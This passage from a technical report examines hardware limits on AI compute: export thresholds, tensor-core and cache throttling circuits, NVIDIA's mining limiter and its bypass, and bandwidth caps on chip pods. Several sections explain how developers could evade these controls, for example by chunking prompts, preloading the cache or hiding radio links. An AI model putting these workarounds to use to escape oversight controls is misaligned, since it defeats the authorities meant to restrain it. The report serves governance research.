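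These limits work only if the chips are no faster than their specifications. Under the January rule, an independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample from each batch, and the exporter must explain any change in a model's specifications since its launch. Xing's results show why such tests are difficult. The mining card's 16-bit arithmetic ran at about 50 trillion operations a second in some programs and at 6.3 trillion in others, which would put its TPP at 808 or about 100. If its 70 SMs had tensor cores that worked as well as the A100's, its TPP would be about 3,200. A laboratory therefore has to look for the highest speed the chip can reach. Because it tests before export, it also can't detect whether the buyer later removes a firmware limit. Disabling SMs is safer in this respect if the manufacturer does it physically.

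### Treaty proposals

A few plans for international agreements on AI also include limits on arithmetic. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight detailed proposals. Only two included limits on operation rates and precision, while five included limits on the bandwidth or delay of data transfers and four included kill switches.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how countries could check that nobody is secretly training a large model. It lists chips that can only run finished models, or only do certain kinds of AI work, among the technologies that governments would have to start developing early. Limits on arithmetic rate and precision look like a natural way to build such a chip, since training does more arithmetic than decode and has traditionally used wider number formats.

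A deep cut in the operation rate would certainly hurt training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a licensing scheme from RAND, a US research organisation, in which a GPU would fall back to 1% of its computing performance when its licence expired. If this meant 1% of the H200's tensor-core rate, training would take about a hundred times as long, and Llama 2 13B would need over 20 seconds to read the 8,192-token prompt. But by the roofline model it would write the answer at full speed, about 147 tokens a second, because decode for a single user needs only about 5 trillion operations a second and the chip could do almost 10 trillion. The real speed could be much lower, because the tensor cores also spend operations on padding and the roofline model is unreliable for such extreme cuts. Even so, such a chip would come close to what Scher and Thiergart want, because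 it could answer one user at a time and would be almost useless for training.

Switching off the tensor cores entirely would have a milder effect than this, because the H200's ordinary arithmetic units can multiply matrices too. They do about 134 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so prefill and training would slow down about sevenfold. Decode for a single user might not slow down at all.

### Can software change formats?

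Banning particular precisions is weaker than limiting speed, because AI software can switch to another precision. For years most developers trained models by multiplying 16-bit numbers and adding the results in 32 bits. In 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model largely in 8-bit arithmetic, and in 2025 NVIDIA trained a 12-billion-parameter model mostly in 4-bit arithmetic. Finished models often run in 8 or 4 bits with little loss of quality.

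If a treaty banned arithmetic below 16 bits, developers would go back to 16-bit arithmetic, which is half as fast as 8-bit on an H200 and a quarter as fast as 4-bit on NVIDIA's B200. The quality of their models would not suffer. Decode would slow down by less than these ratios, because its speed depends on how many bytes the weights take up in memory, not on the format of the multiplication, and software can store weights in 4 bits and expand them to 16 just before multiplying them. Xing's tests are consistent with this. The compressed models sped up when the card's 32-bit arithmetic did, which suggests that the software was calculating in a much wider format than it stored.

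Now suppose that the treaty allowed only 8-bit arithmetic, in the hope of permitting the use of models but not their training. Software can split a 16-bit whole number into two 8-bit parts. Multiplying two such numbers then takes four smaller multiplications:

(a₁ + a₂) × (b₁ + b₂) = a₁b₁ + a₁b₂ + a₂b₁ + a₂b₂.

A 16-bit multiplication can be built from four 8-bit ones by splitting each number into two parts. The H200 does 8-bit multiplications twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so this would take about twice as long as a direct 16-bit multiplication, plus the time for some extra additions. Floating-point numbers are harder to split because each part also has to cover the right range of magnitudes. Many developers would simply train in 8 bits instead.

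Either ban would slow a determined developer by a factor of about two to four on these chips, and the developer could make up for that by using more chips. A ban would have to cover every format on the tensor cores to slow the developer much more, which would amount to switching the tensor cores off.

### Does an arithmetic limit slow everything?

Limiting only the tensor cores would barely slow a typical physics or graphics program, which does its calculations on the ordinary units. The H20 is a real example of a chip with this kind of limit. It kept two-thirds of the H200's ordinary 32-bit arithmetic speed but only 15% of its tensor-core speed. The usual objection to cutting arithmetic, that every program needs it, is a good argument against disabling cores, since Ma and Forzani found in simulation that this slowed nearly all the non-AI programs they tried along with the language model.

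The separation between AI and other work is imperfect. Games use tensor cores to sharpen images, a feature Wuebbling lists among the selling points of NVIDIA's gaming cards. Some scientific software now uses the speed of tensor cores to build 64-bit results from many low-precision multiplications, so limiting the cores would slow it too. Data centres do far more AI work than work of these kinds, so the reply to the objection largely succeeds.

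A limit on tensor cores can only separate AI from other workloads. An authority that slowed the tensor cores in a whole data centre would slow harmless and dangerous models alike. To avoid slowing harmless AI, the limiter would have to detect what the chip was running.

### Lite Hash Rate

NVIDIA released such a limiter to the mass market in 2021, when miners were buying up gaming cards. IT Pro's *Nvidia's RTX 3060 GPU will self-throttle if used for crypto mining* reports that NVIDIA targeted Ethereum's currency, Ether, because it was thought to earn GPU miners the most. A week before the RTX 3060 went on sale on 25 February, Wuebbling announced that its driver would detect "specific attributes" of Ethereum's mining algorithm and cut the *hash rate*, the number of guesses per second, by about half, while letting games run at full speed. TechRadar's *Cryptominers have already cracked Nvidia's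 RTX 3060 hash rate limiter* reports a drop from 40–45 million guesses per second to 20–25 million.

AnandTech's *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware* predicted that the limiter would be easy to bypass. Ethereum mining was easy to detect, but the block seemed to be in the driver, so miners needed only one altered driver to remove the limit from every RTX 3060. According to TweakTown's *NVIDIA explains 50% crypto mining hash rate drop on GeForce RTX 3060*, an NVIDIA spokesman replied that the driver, the chip and the card's firmware verified each other through a "secure handshake" that prevented anyone from removing the limiter.

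The limit held for less than three weeks. In mid-March NVIDIA published a test driver that mistakenly included internal development code, which lifted the limit in some set-ups. The handshake didn't prevent this, because the driver was genuine. NVIDIA withdrew the driver, but copies were already in circulation.

In May 2021 NVIDIA brought the limiter back on new RTX 3060s, as Laptop Mag's *Nvidia limits Ethereum mining for RTX 3060 again* reports. It also added the limiter to new cards of several other models, which it labelled "Lite Hash Rate". This version lasted longer than the first, slowing miners for about a year. Mining software recovered about 70% of full speed by August and all of it in May 2022, four months before Ethereum stopped using mining. Miners had a strong financial incentive to defeat the limiter, they owned the cards, and once one bypass worked, everyone could download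 it.

An AI limiter in a data centre would have fewer opponents and could put more of its protection in hardware, but the calculations it targets would be harder to recognise. Ethereum's algorithm was public and the same for everyone. The network would have rejected the answers of a miner who changed the calculation to avoid detection, so miners had to attack the limiter itself. An AI developer can change the model, the number format or the order of the calculations, as long as the model still works.

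Ansari describes two ways to recognise AI work. One measures the share of a program's instructions that multiply and add, which is high in AI work. The other feeds measurements such as power, network traffic and core use to a trained classifier, and one such classifier identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. A limiter could use either method to slow the tensor cores for AI work but not for simulations. But the classifier achieved that accuracy when nobody was trying to hide, and Ansari found no systematic tests with disguised workloads. Neither method detects what a model is for, so even a perfect one would only separate AI from other work, which slowing the tensor cores already does fairly well.

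## Limits on cache and on-chip memory

Slowing the movement of data through the L2 cache and shared memory can slow a language model without changing the arithmetic units. In July 2026, Ma, Forzani and colleagues at Princeton University published circuit designs for doing this while a chip is running. They have simulated the designs but not built a chip with them.

An earlier post on Ma's blog, haiyuem, explains why the work targets running models rather than training. Training needs a lot of hardware and usually happens in a controlled setting, while a running model may have tools that can cause harm outside the computer.

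### Ten ways to slow the memory path

The Princeton researchers used Accel-Sim, a cycle-by-cycle GPU simulator, configured to resemble an A100. Most of their tests use two matrix multiplications with dimensions from Mixtral 8x7B. The prefill test processes 4,096 tokens together, like one long prompt. The decode test processes 128 tokens, one for each of 128 requests.

Two of the tested limits shrink the L2 cache, which is organized like a grid. The address of a piece of data determines its row, or *set*, and the data can go in any of the 16 slots, or *ways*, in that row. Designers can therefore shrink the cache by removing whole rows or by removing slots from every row.

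The researchers cut each resource in steps to an eighth of its normal amount, or raised a delay to eight times its normal length. The deepest cuts had these effects:

| Limit | Loss of speed in prefill | Loss of speed in decode | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 size, fewer ways | 80% | 3% | yes |
| L2 size, fewer sets | 71% | 1% | |
| L2 delay | 3% | 80% | yes |
| L2 response rate | 66% | 19% | yes |
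| Shared memory accesses per cycle | 63% | 17% | yes |
| On-chip network clock | 87% | 59% | |
| L2 clock | 70% | 30% | |
| HBM clock | 60% | 68% | |
| HBM bus width | 34% | 51% | |
| HBM delay | 12% | 36% | |

An 80% loss of speed means the work takes five times as long. If speed fell in proportion to the resource, cutting the resource to an eighth would reduce speed by 87.5%.

The researchers wanted limits that would slow AI substantially, have little effect on the rest of the chip and need few new circuits. Ma's blog post had picked memory bandwidth as the best target, but in the simulations the HBM limits put more strain on the whole memory system, which other programs on the chip also need. Removing cache sets changes which set each address maps to, and at some settings too much data mapped to the same sets, so removing more sets did not always reduce speed further.

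Slowing the on-chip network, which connects the SMs to the L2, greatly reduced performance in both phases. The researchers consider it a reasonable option but didn't design a circuit for it, and it slows all data that crosses the chip. AMD's MI300X can already adjust its network speed, so such a limiter might need little new hardware.

### Four circuits

To shrink the L2, the researchers *mask ways*. The L2 consists of banks that work side by side, and each bank stores a row of 16 bits for every throttling level, one bit per way. When the bank has to make room for new data, it considers only the ways that the current row permits. At the deepest level, two of the 16 remain. A *flip-flop* is a circuit that holds one bit, so the masks need

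16 ways × 8 levels × 40 banks = 5,120 flip-flops.

(The researchers give this as the cost per level, but it already covers all eight. One level takes 640.)

The layout they assumed is realistic. *Uncovering the Memory Hierarchy of Modern NVIDIA GPUs for Accurate Simulation* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) timed memory accesses on an A800, the A100's export version, and found the same 40 banks and 16 ways. An H100 has 80 banks, so its masks would need 10,240 flip-flops, a trivial number on a chip with 80 billion transistors.

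The L2 delay holds each request for up to 1,600 cycles before it enters the cache. The researchers allow one 256-bit buffer and one 11-bit counter per bank, or 10,680 flip-flops in total. This looks too low. At the maximum delay, a bank with room for only one waiting request can accept only one every 1,600 cycles. Even if each request fetched 128 bytes, 40 such banks would deliver about 4.5 GB a second, while the A100's HBM can supply more than 1,500 GB a second. Decode would then run hundreds of times slower, not five times slower as in the simulation. To delay requests without reducing throughput this much, each bank would need a queue with room for many requests, which is feasible but takes more circuitry.

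To limit the L2's response rate, a counter in each bank issues one credit every few cycles, and the bank must use one to send each response. With one credit every eight cycles, the bank sends at most one response every eight cycles on average. An unused credit stays available, so a response that is ready slightly late doesn't have to wait for the next one. This circuit takes 10,400 flip-flops.

The fourth limiter sits inside each SM. Shared memory has 32 banks, and normally each can serve one request per cycle. The limiter merges them into fewer virtual banks, each of which can serve one request per cycle. With four virtual banks of eight real banks each, shared memory can serve at most four requests per cycle. The limiter needs no extra flip-flops because it picks among the current requests without storing anything.

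This limiter originated in *The AI Kill Switch*, a Princeton undergraduate thesis by Malek (2026). Malek wrote and tested it in register-transfer code, from which engineers generate real circuits. It is therefore closer to hardware than the other three limiters, for which the Princeton researchers describe only simulator versions and cost estimates.

### Why prefill and decode have different weak points

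Shrinking the L2 cache slows prefill because the cache evicts shared data before all the SMs that need it have read it. The slowdown starts quite suddenly, once the shared data no longer fits. Decode reads each weight once per step, so a smaller cache barely slows it.

Prefill also needs a fast L2. A 256-by-128 tile performs about 85 operations for each byte its SM requests, so an A100 running at its full 312 trillion operations a second would draw about 3.7 TB a second from the L2. In decode, the L2 mostly passes on data from HBM, which supplies less than half that much per second, so the L2 has bandwidth to spare. Shared memory feeds the same data to the tensor cores, so prefill also loads it more heavily than decode does.

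The L2 delay has the opposite effect, because an SM can hide a wait by switching between groups of threads. For example, suppose each group computes for 100 cycles and then waits for its next data. With a wait of 200 cycles, an SM with four groups is always busy, and so is one with 20. If the wait grows to 1,600 cycles, the SM with 20 groups stays busy, but the SM with four works for only 400 of every 1,700 cycles and loses 76% of its speed. According to the Princeton researchers, the prefill multiplication has enough groups ready to run to cover the delay, but the decode multiplication does not.

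The effect of each limiter depends on how many tokens the chip processes together, whatever the phase. As the researchers raised this number from 128 to 4,096, the L2 delay gradually lost its effect and the other three limiters gained theirs, overtaking it somewhere between 512 and 1,024 tokens. An authority that used only one limiter would therefore barely affect either small or large batches.

The researchers also estimated the effect on whole models by adding up the times of the main operations in each layer of DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B, and found the same pattern. For DeepSeek-V3, however, they used the dimensions of its few ordinary layers. Most of its layers send each token to 8 of 256 experts, so a prompt of 4,096 tokens gives each expert only about 128 tokens on average. Prefill in those layers therefore uses the hardware much as decode does, and the limiters meant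 for prefill would probably have little effect on it unless the server processed many prompts at once.

The L2 delay may slow a model less when its answers are long, because the delay slows attention far less than it slows the multiplications that involve weights. This hardly affected the estimates, because each simulated request had only about 2,000 tokens of earlier text on average. But in Llama 3 70B, the KV cache of a 32,000-token request is about a thirteenth the size of the weights, so with 13 such requests in a batch, the chip would read about as much data for attention as for the weights. A model that reasons at length might therefore lose much less than 80% of its speed. The researchers tested no batch smaller than 128, so the effect on a single copy of a model working alone is also unknown.

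### How quickly the limits take hold

Each limiter can switch to a new level in one clock cycle, but the workload takes longer to settle at its new speed. In the prefill simulations, settling took about 5,000 cycles after the deepest cut to shared memory and 5,000 to 7,000 after a cut to the L2's response rate, which is 3.5 to 5 microseconds at the A100's 1,410 MHz. Settling took about 80,000 cycles after cache ways were masked. The researchers convert this to about 50 milliseconds, but at 1,410 MHz it is 57 microseconds.

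Even this is more than 150 times as fast as changing the clock through the driver, which had a median time of at least 9.5 milliseconds on the GPUs Cui and colleagues tested. In the circuit described in *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor* (Forzani, 2026), checking that an order to slow down is genuine would add about 1,376 cycles, or one microsecond.

The researchers give no settling time for the L2 delay. They measured speed by counting instructions, and under this limit the SMs kept starting instructions at nearly the usual rate for most of the run. The slowdown appeared at the end, when a few remaining instructions took very long to finish.

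Way masking takes effect slowly because the mask only keeps new data out, and data already in the masked ways stays readable. Server processors behave the same way. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *User Interface for Resource Control feature (resctrl)* (2016), moving a program to a smaller share of the cache does not remove the data it has already cached. Linux relies on this in a feature that lets an administrator load data into part of the cache and then stop every program from adding more there, which keeps the data available for fast reading.

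A program could use the same trick against the Princeton mask by filling the L2 cache with data it needs constantly before the cut. Afterward, it could keep reading up to 35 MB of that data from the A100's 40 MB cache. This is a tiny part of a large model's weights, but it might help a small model. Emptying the masked ways at the moment of the cut would prevent this, but the researchers left that step out to keep the circuit simple.

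### Other programs on the same chip

To measure selectivity, the Princeton researchers ran six scientific computing, graphics and format conversion programs from CUDA Samples, NVIDIA's collection of demonstration programs. The three L2 limiters slowed all six far less than the language model work they targeted. The shared-memory limiter did the same for five of the six. The exception was a physics program that relies on shared memory to update each point of a three-dimensional grid from its neighbours. All four limiters were more selective than disabling SMs.

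Another advantage of the shared-memory limiter is that it works separately in each SM, so a chip could throttle some SMs and leave the rest at full speed for other users.

Six demonstration programs at their default sizes are a small sample, and other programs depend heavily on the L2. Pan, An and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting the Next Generation of Asynchronous, Distributed GPUs for the AI Era*, simulated the effect of having less usable cache. The H100's L2 is split into two halves that often hold copies of the same data, which leaves less room for different data. A program that analyses networks of connected points took 24% longer with this split L2 than on a simulated H100 with an undivided one. Part of an image-recognition model ran 20.7% faster on the undivided cache. Cutting the L2 to an eighth of its size would remove much more capacity, so it would probably slow such programs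 badly.

In the same simulations, prefill attention lost no speed, although it missed 20% more often in the nearer half of the L2. A mild cut in L2 size can therefore slow harmless programs without slowing part of a language model's work. Way masking is selective only if the cut is deep enough to slow the model, and even then only compared with programs that reuse little data.

### Two limits at once

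The Princeton researchers set each of their limits to roughly halve the speed and then simulated them in pairs. A job that normally takes 10 seconds would take about 20 under either limit alone. If the two limits act independently, it should take about 40 under both.

Most pairs of limits caused less than a fourfold slowdown, because once one limit has created a bottleneck, a second limit in the same place adds little. A few pairs caused a larger slowdown than expected. In prefill, shrinking the L2 sends more requests to HBM, so slowing HBM as well hurts more than it would with a full-sized cache. In decode, the HBM clock and the width of the HBM bus together determine memory bandwidth, and cutting both made requests to HBM pile up.

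The researchers score each pair with this formula:

score = log [(P with both limits × P with none) ÷ (P with the first × P with the second)].

They define P as performance and read a positive score as a slowdown worse than the limits would cause if their effects were independent. That reading is right only if P is the running time. If the pair in the example took 50 seconds, the running times would give log [(50 × 10) ÷ (20 × 20)] = log 1.25, which is positive. Using speed, which is one divided by running time, would give log 0.8, which is negative.

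Every pair of limits that the researchers single out as especially damaging includes an HBM limit, which they advise against when other programs share the chip. A better reason to combine the four limiters they chose is to slow both small and large batches. The L2 delay slows small batches and the other three slow large ones, so an authority would need the L2 delay and at least one of the others.

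### How far to trust the simulations

Accel-Sim can be very inaccurate for individual programs. *Analyzing Modern NVIDIA GPU cores* (2025) compared it with a real RTX A6000 on 143 programs. Its error was at least 100% for ten of them and 543% in the worst case. When Wang and colleagues configured a newer version with the A800's published memory specifications, its average error was still 32.5%. Modelling the real layout of the caches reduced this to 28.0%.

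The largest effects in the Princeton study would still be large even with errors of this size. If the simulator made the unthrottled run 32% too short and the throttled run 32% too long, a simulated fivefold slowdown would really be a slowdown of about 2.6 times, or a 61% loss of speed. The errors would partly cancel out if the simulator misjudged both runs in the same direction. The small effects are much less certain, since a simulated 3% loss could be zero or considerably more than 3% on a real chip.

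The simulation may also overstate how much L2 is usable. Accel-Sim treats the cache as a single unit, while real data-centre GPUs keep duplicate copies of data in its two halves. *Dissecting How Die Scaling Breaks GPU Fine-grained Scheduling* (2026) reports that this duplication leaves 65.8% of the L2 effectively usable on an H200 and 64.7% on a B200. On such chips, masking cache ways might slow prefill sooner than the simulation predicts.

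Pan and colleagues found that the older version of Accel-Sim was off by 46% on matrix multiplications written for the H100, because it lacks several of Hopper's features, including the copy engine that moves tiles into shared memory. The Princeton researchers expect their results to carry over to newer GPUs, since these still move data through an L2 cache and shared memory. That expectation is reasonable for the general pattern of their results, but not for the percentages.

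The study did not test training. Training uses large matrix multiplications like those in prefill, so the same three limiters should slow it, except where the links between chips already limit its speed. The study also did not simulate several chips working together, although none of its three models fits on one A100 in 16-bit form. Splitting a model across chips changes the size of the matrices on each chip, and therefore which limiter works best.

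### Can software adapt?

The Princeton researchers argue that rewriting software would recover little of the lost speed. Most of the programs they simulated came from CUTLASS, NVIDIA's library for matrix multiplication. The programs already divide work into tiles and balance it across the SMs. The researchers expect further tuning to bring only marginal gains once the throttled part of the chip is the bottleneck. If an AI switched to a simpler model instead, the limit would be working as intended.

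They did not test this by trying to rewrite a program for a throttled chip, and their results suggest a way around one of the limits. Masking cache ways slows a 4,096-token multiplication by 80% but a 128-token one by only 3%. Software could therefore split a long prompt into 128-token pieces, as serving programs can already do with larger pieces. The multiplication from Mixtral would then perform about 123 operations per byte, below the A100's balance point of about 200. By the roofline model, it would run at roughly 60% of full speed, three times as fast as leaving the prompt whole. An authority could respond by also turning on the L2 delay, which slows small pieces.

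Hopper chips can reduce L2 traffic because their copy engine can fetch data once and broadcast it to every SM that needs it. For example, if eight SMs work on a block of tiles four high and two wide, each normally fetches its own band of rows and band of columns, for 16 fetches in total. Only four of the row bands and two of the column bands are different, so sharing reduces this to 6. In Pan and colleagues' simulations, multiplications that did not share fetches ran up to 2.64 times faster with more L2 bandwidth, while those with wide sharing gained little. With a limited response rate, software that shares its fetches could therefore get more than twice as much done as software that does not. The A100 cannot broadcast fetches in this way, so the Princeton simulations could not show the difference.

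The L2 delay looks harder to avoid. A program can request data earlier, but it then has to store that data until it is needed. Pan and colleagues tried this with a recommendation model that fetches data from another GPU. Requesting data further ahead helped at first, but the gains levelled off because the early requests used up the SMs' registers. On the H20, a read takes about 276 cycles from the nearer half of the L2 and 446 from the farther half. Wang and colleagues placed data in the nearer half wherever possible, but this made decode attention only 10 to 12% faster. Neither test involved a throttled L2, but both suggest that software has limited ability to hide a long delay.

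### Partitioning features in current products

Chip companies already sell features that divide up caches and memory bandwidth, usually to stop one customer's programs from slowing another's. They show that parts of the Princeton design work in silicon. The main differences are in how finely they divide the chip, when they can change and who controls them:

| Feature | What it limits | When the limit can change |
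|---|---|---|
| Intel Cache Allocation Technology | cache space for a group of programs | at any time |
| NVIDIA Multi-Instance GPU | SMs, L2, memory size and memory bandwidth together | when the GPU is idle |
| NVIDIA Multi-Process Service | share of SMs for a program | when the program starts |
| Princeton limiters | L2 size, delay or response rate, or shared memory accesses | while a program runs |

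The way mask closely resembles Intel's Cache Allocation Technology. Intel's *Introduction to Cache Allocation Technology* describes how software assigns programs to classes, each with a mask that marks the parts of the cache its programs may fill. On a processor with a 20-bit mask, each bit stands for 5% of the cache. Intel's *Usage Models for Cache Allocation Technology* says that software can change these shares at any time. The Princeton version is simpler because it applies one mask to the whole chip, so the hardware doesn't have to track which program made each request. But slowing a dangerous program this way also slows any harmless program that needs the L2.

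Intel processors can also limit memory bandwidth, but the Linux kernel documentation gives an example of how such a limit can fail. In the example, each core can draw up to 10 GB a second, and all the cores share a connection that carries 100 GB a second. If an administrator limits 20 cores to half their normal rate, they can still draw 5 GB a second each and fill the connection, so the limit does not reduce the total. A limiter placed at the shared L2, like the one that rations responses, avoids this problem.

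NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU makes much deeper cuts. According to NVIDIA's *Concepts* page, it divides the memory system of an A100 into eighths and its SMs into sevenths, and gives each part its own paths through the on-chip network, L2 banks and memory controllers. A program in the smallest part of a 40 GB A100 has a seventh of the SMs, an eighth of the L2 and 5 GB of memory with an eighth of the bandwidth. By the roofline model, prefill would run at about a seventh of full speed and decode at an eighth. The limit therefore slows both phases, but it slows other programs just as much. A model such as Llama 2 13B, with 26 GB of weights, would not fit in that memory.

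An administrator can impose this limit today, although enabling the feature requires a GPU reset, according to NVIDIA's *Multi-Instance GPU* page. An operator can also undo it with the same tools. Intel's cache masks have the same weakness because system software sets them. The Princeton researchers avoid this weakness by making their controls inaccessible to software and assuming that a trusted outside party triggers them.

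## Limits on the links between chips

An authority could slow the links between chips while leaving every chip at full speed. Training a large model takes thousands of chips that exchange data at every step. Serving a finished model also needs fast links, but only within the group of chips that holds one copy of it. Several researchers therefore propose dividing chips into small groups called *pods*. Chips in a pod would keep their fast links to each other, but all data entering or leaving the pod would pass through a slow link.

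Scher and Thiergart worked out such a limit in 2024 for Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta. Its 16-bit weights take up 810 GB, more than a server with eight H100s can hold. They estimate that serving the best models at the time took around ten chips, and that larger pods of perhaps 128 would be more efficient. While a pod serves users, only prompts and answers cross its boundary. When several pods train a model together, each holds a full copy of the model, and gradients also have to pass between the pods.

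### Gradients and tokens

Consider a model with 70 billion parameters. At two bytes each, its gradients take up 140 GB. At every training step, each pod sends its gradients to a central server and receives the average of all pods' gradients, so it moves

2 × 70 billion × 2 bytes = 280 GB.

Network speeds are given in bits per second, and a byte is eight bits. A 400 Gb/s link, which is common inside data centres, moves 280 GB in 5.6 seconds, while a 1 Mb/s link takes about 26 days.

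This calculation assumes that the pods do not compress the gradients, the network adds no overhead, and the limit applies to sent and received traffic combined. If a pod can send and receive at the full rate simultaneously, the times halve to 2.8 seconds and 13 days.

Text needs far less bandwidth. Scher and Thiergart allow 17 bits per token, which is enough to number every entry in a vocabulary of 128,000. From Meta's published speeds, they estimate that 128 H100s running the 405B model could process 40,000 prompt tokens a second or generate 8,000 answer tokens a second. The prompt tokens would take 680 Kb/s and the answer tokens 136 Kb/s, so either would fit within 1 Mb/s. Training the same model across pods in the ordinary way would take about 131 GB a second in each direction, roughly 1.5 million times as much as the prompt tokens.

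Even for serving, 1 Mb/s could be too little. Chat services often send each token separately with a wrapper of labels. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) put this wrapper at about 200 bytes in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. At that size, 8,000 tokens a second would take 13 Mb/s, so the operator would have to add the wrapper outside the pod. Small models also handle more tokens. In the Erlangen tests, each H200 running Llama 3 8B handled 2,418 a second. At that rate, a pod of 128 would need about 5 Mb/s unless it compressed the text.

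### Fixed sets, adjustable caps and switches

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes two designs that build the limit into the hardware. In a *fixed set*, each chip may exchange data at high speed only with the other chips in its pod. A security circuit checks for unauthorised changes, such as an extra chip, and can disable the pod if it finds any. These checks complicate repairs, because chips in large clusters fail regularly and the operator needs an approved way to replace them.

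An *adjustable cap* limits how many chips can connect or how much data they can exchange in total, and only a trusted authority can change it. Each chip has a cryptographic identity, and chips check each other's identities before they exchange data. An adjustable cap suits an operator whose permissions change over time, but an attacker who could forge the authority's instructions could raise it.

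Both designs need some component to count the connected chips. Cluster management software has information about all of them, but the operator controls that software. Network cards and switches are less exposed to the operator's software, but they receive information only about the devices directly connected to them. O'Gara and colleagues suggest encrypting all data that leaves a chip and giving the keys only to chips that are allowed to work together. The H100 already has encryption circuits for its connection to the server's CPU, but it would probably need more for its NVLink ports.

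Scher and Thiergart's design works with existing chips. The operator connects each pod to the outside through network equipment with a physical switch that allows either a normal speed, such as 400 Gb/s, or a very low one, such as 1 Mb/s. Inspectors and security cameras check the switch and the cables. Inspectors don't need to see the model's weights, its training data or the operator's code, any of which a country might refuse to show a rival.

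A few hidden connections could defeat any of these designs. The chips in a pod can first average their gradients among themselves, so one device per pod is enough to send the result out. A hidden radio running at 500 Mb/s, about the speed of a 5G phone, would move the 280 GB in 75 minutes instead of 26 days. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest putting each pod in a *Faraday cage*, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals.

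### A hundred times slower

Scher and Thiergart aim to make large training runs about 100 times slower than on fast links. They assume that a determined developer could exchange gradients 100 times less often and compress them 100-fold. That would cut the traffic for Llama 3.1 405B from 131 GB to 13.1 MB a second in each direction. A cap of 1 Mb/s in each direction allows 0.125 MB a second, about a hundredth of the reduced traffic.

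A cap cannot slow a run by a factor greater than the number of pods in it, because the developer can always train on a single pod. Meta's run used about 128 pods' worth of chips, so a hundredfold slowdown is close to the maximum. For a run on ten pods, the maximum is tenfold.

A single pod can still train a model. A pod of 128 H100s running at 40% of its peak arithmetic speed would take about four years to train a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens. A model a tenth of that size would take about five months on the same text.

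A developer could also split the model by layers, so that each pod runs a few layers and passes the results to the next. This method, called *pipeline parallelism*, avoids exchanging full sets of gradients, but each link then has to carry a long list of numbers for every token. Scher and Thiergart calculate that with 5,000 16-bit numbers per token, a 1 Mb/s link would carry 12.5 tokens a second. Compressing the lists 100-fold would raise this to 1,250, while Meta's run processed 2.6 million tokens a second. The developer could design a model that passes even less data between its layers, but the remaining gap is about 2,000-fold.

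The cap also causes a problem for serving models, because loading the 405B model into a pod at 1 Mb/s would take about 75 days. Scher and Thiergart would therefore let operators switch to full speed occasionally, for example once every 48 hours. Pods training together could use that window as a loophole to exchange their results. If the transfer took 5.6 seconds and each training step took six seconds, they could train separately for 28,800 steps between exchanges. Nobody has shown that training works well with such long gaps, and the authority could make it harder still to train this way by allowing only incoming data during the window.

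They rate the feasibility of the proposal as high and estimate that developing it would take less than two years. Most of the work would go into switches that inspectors can check easily and into preventing hidden connections. They also name several drawbacks:

- A government that left the treaty could restore the fast links quickly.
- Pictures, sound and video need much more bandwidth than text. A 2 MB image would occupy a 1 Mb/s link for 16 seconds.
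- The authority would have to revise the cap as training methods improve, and a badly chosen cap would make serving less efficient.

### Export limits on link speed

The United States has already tried a much looser limit. According to Arent Fox's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022), the export rule of October 2022 covered chips whose links to other chips could carry 600 GB a second or more, counting all inputs and outputs in both directions. The rule applied to chips that "have or are programmable to have" that speed, so a manufacturer could not avoid it with a setting that the buyer could reverse.

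NVIDIA's A100 was right at this threshold, with 600 GB a second over NVLink alone. NVIDIA reduced the speed to 400 GB a second on both the A800, down from the A100's 600, and the H800, down from the H100's 900. Tom's Hardware's *US Prohibits Exports of Nvidia's A800 and H800 to China* notes that Intel made a similar change to its Gaudi 2 chip, and that the rule never restricted the computing performance of chips sold to China.

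DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s and explains in its technical report (2024) how it adapted the training to the available links. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model whose experts were spread across servers, so the intermediate results for each token had to travel between servers and back. Without special measures, this transfer took about as long as the arithmetic. DeepSeek scheduled the work so that chips sent one batch of data while they calculated with another, and it limited each token to experts on at most four servers. It also avoided splitting individual matrices across chips, which needs the fastest links.

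These measures took engineering time and computing capacity. DeepSeek set aside 20 of each H800's 132 SMs, about 15% of the chip's cores, to manage communication. The export limit probably accounts for only part of that, since an H100 would also have needed some SMs for this. The rule had slowed NVLink, which connects chips inside a server, but the network between DeepSeek's servers ran at the usual 400 Gb/s per chip. The whole run took about 2.8 million GPU hours, or roughly eight weeks on all the chips. Without a matching run on H100s, nobody can say exactly how much faster H100s would have been.

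The Bureau of Industry and Security had already dropped link speed as a criterion in October 2023, when it introduced the performance-density test. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that the agency believed chips made to fit the old limits could "provide nearly comparable AI model training capability". According to Export Compliance Daily, US officials told reporters that the density threshold would cover the A800 and H800.

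In late 2026, US rules still set no maximum link speed. Under the January rule, exporters only have to declare a chip's link speed and have a laboratory confirm it (Federal Register, 2026). The November rule on remote access counts what Morrison Foerster calls "linked data centers" together. Connecting sites can therefore bring an operator over the licensing threshold, but the rule doesn't slow the links.

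The failure of the 2022 rule is weak evidence about a cap of 1 Mb/s. The H800's 400 GB a second is 3.2 million times as fast, and that is for one chip, while Scher and Thiergart's cap applies to a pod of 128. The episode does show that developers can work around a moderate cut in link speed with modest sacrifices, but DeepSeek never had to deal with a cut of several million times. Under the condition described earlier for when chips wait on their links, reducing NVLink from 900 to 400 GB a second means that each chip has to process 2.25 times as many tokens between exchanges to stay busy.

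### Training with few exchanges

Pods can also train for longer between exchanges. DiLoCo, a method that researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2023, gives each pod a copy of the model and its own share of the training text. Each pod then trains its copy for many steps without contacting the others. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by a team at Google, explains what happens next. Each pod calculates

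change = weights at the last exchange − weights now.

The pods average these changes, treat the average as a gradient, and use it to update the shared model. The update also includes some momentum from earlier exchanges, which gives better models than averaging the weights alone. All pods then continue from the updated model. With 500 steps between exchanges, they send 500 times less data in total.

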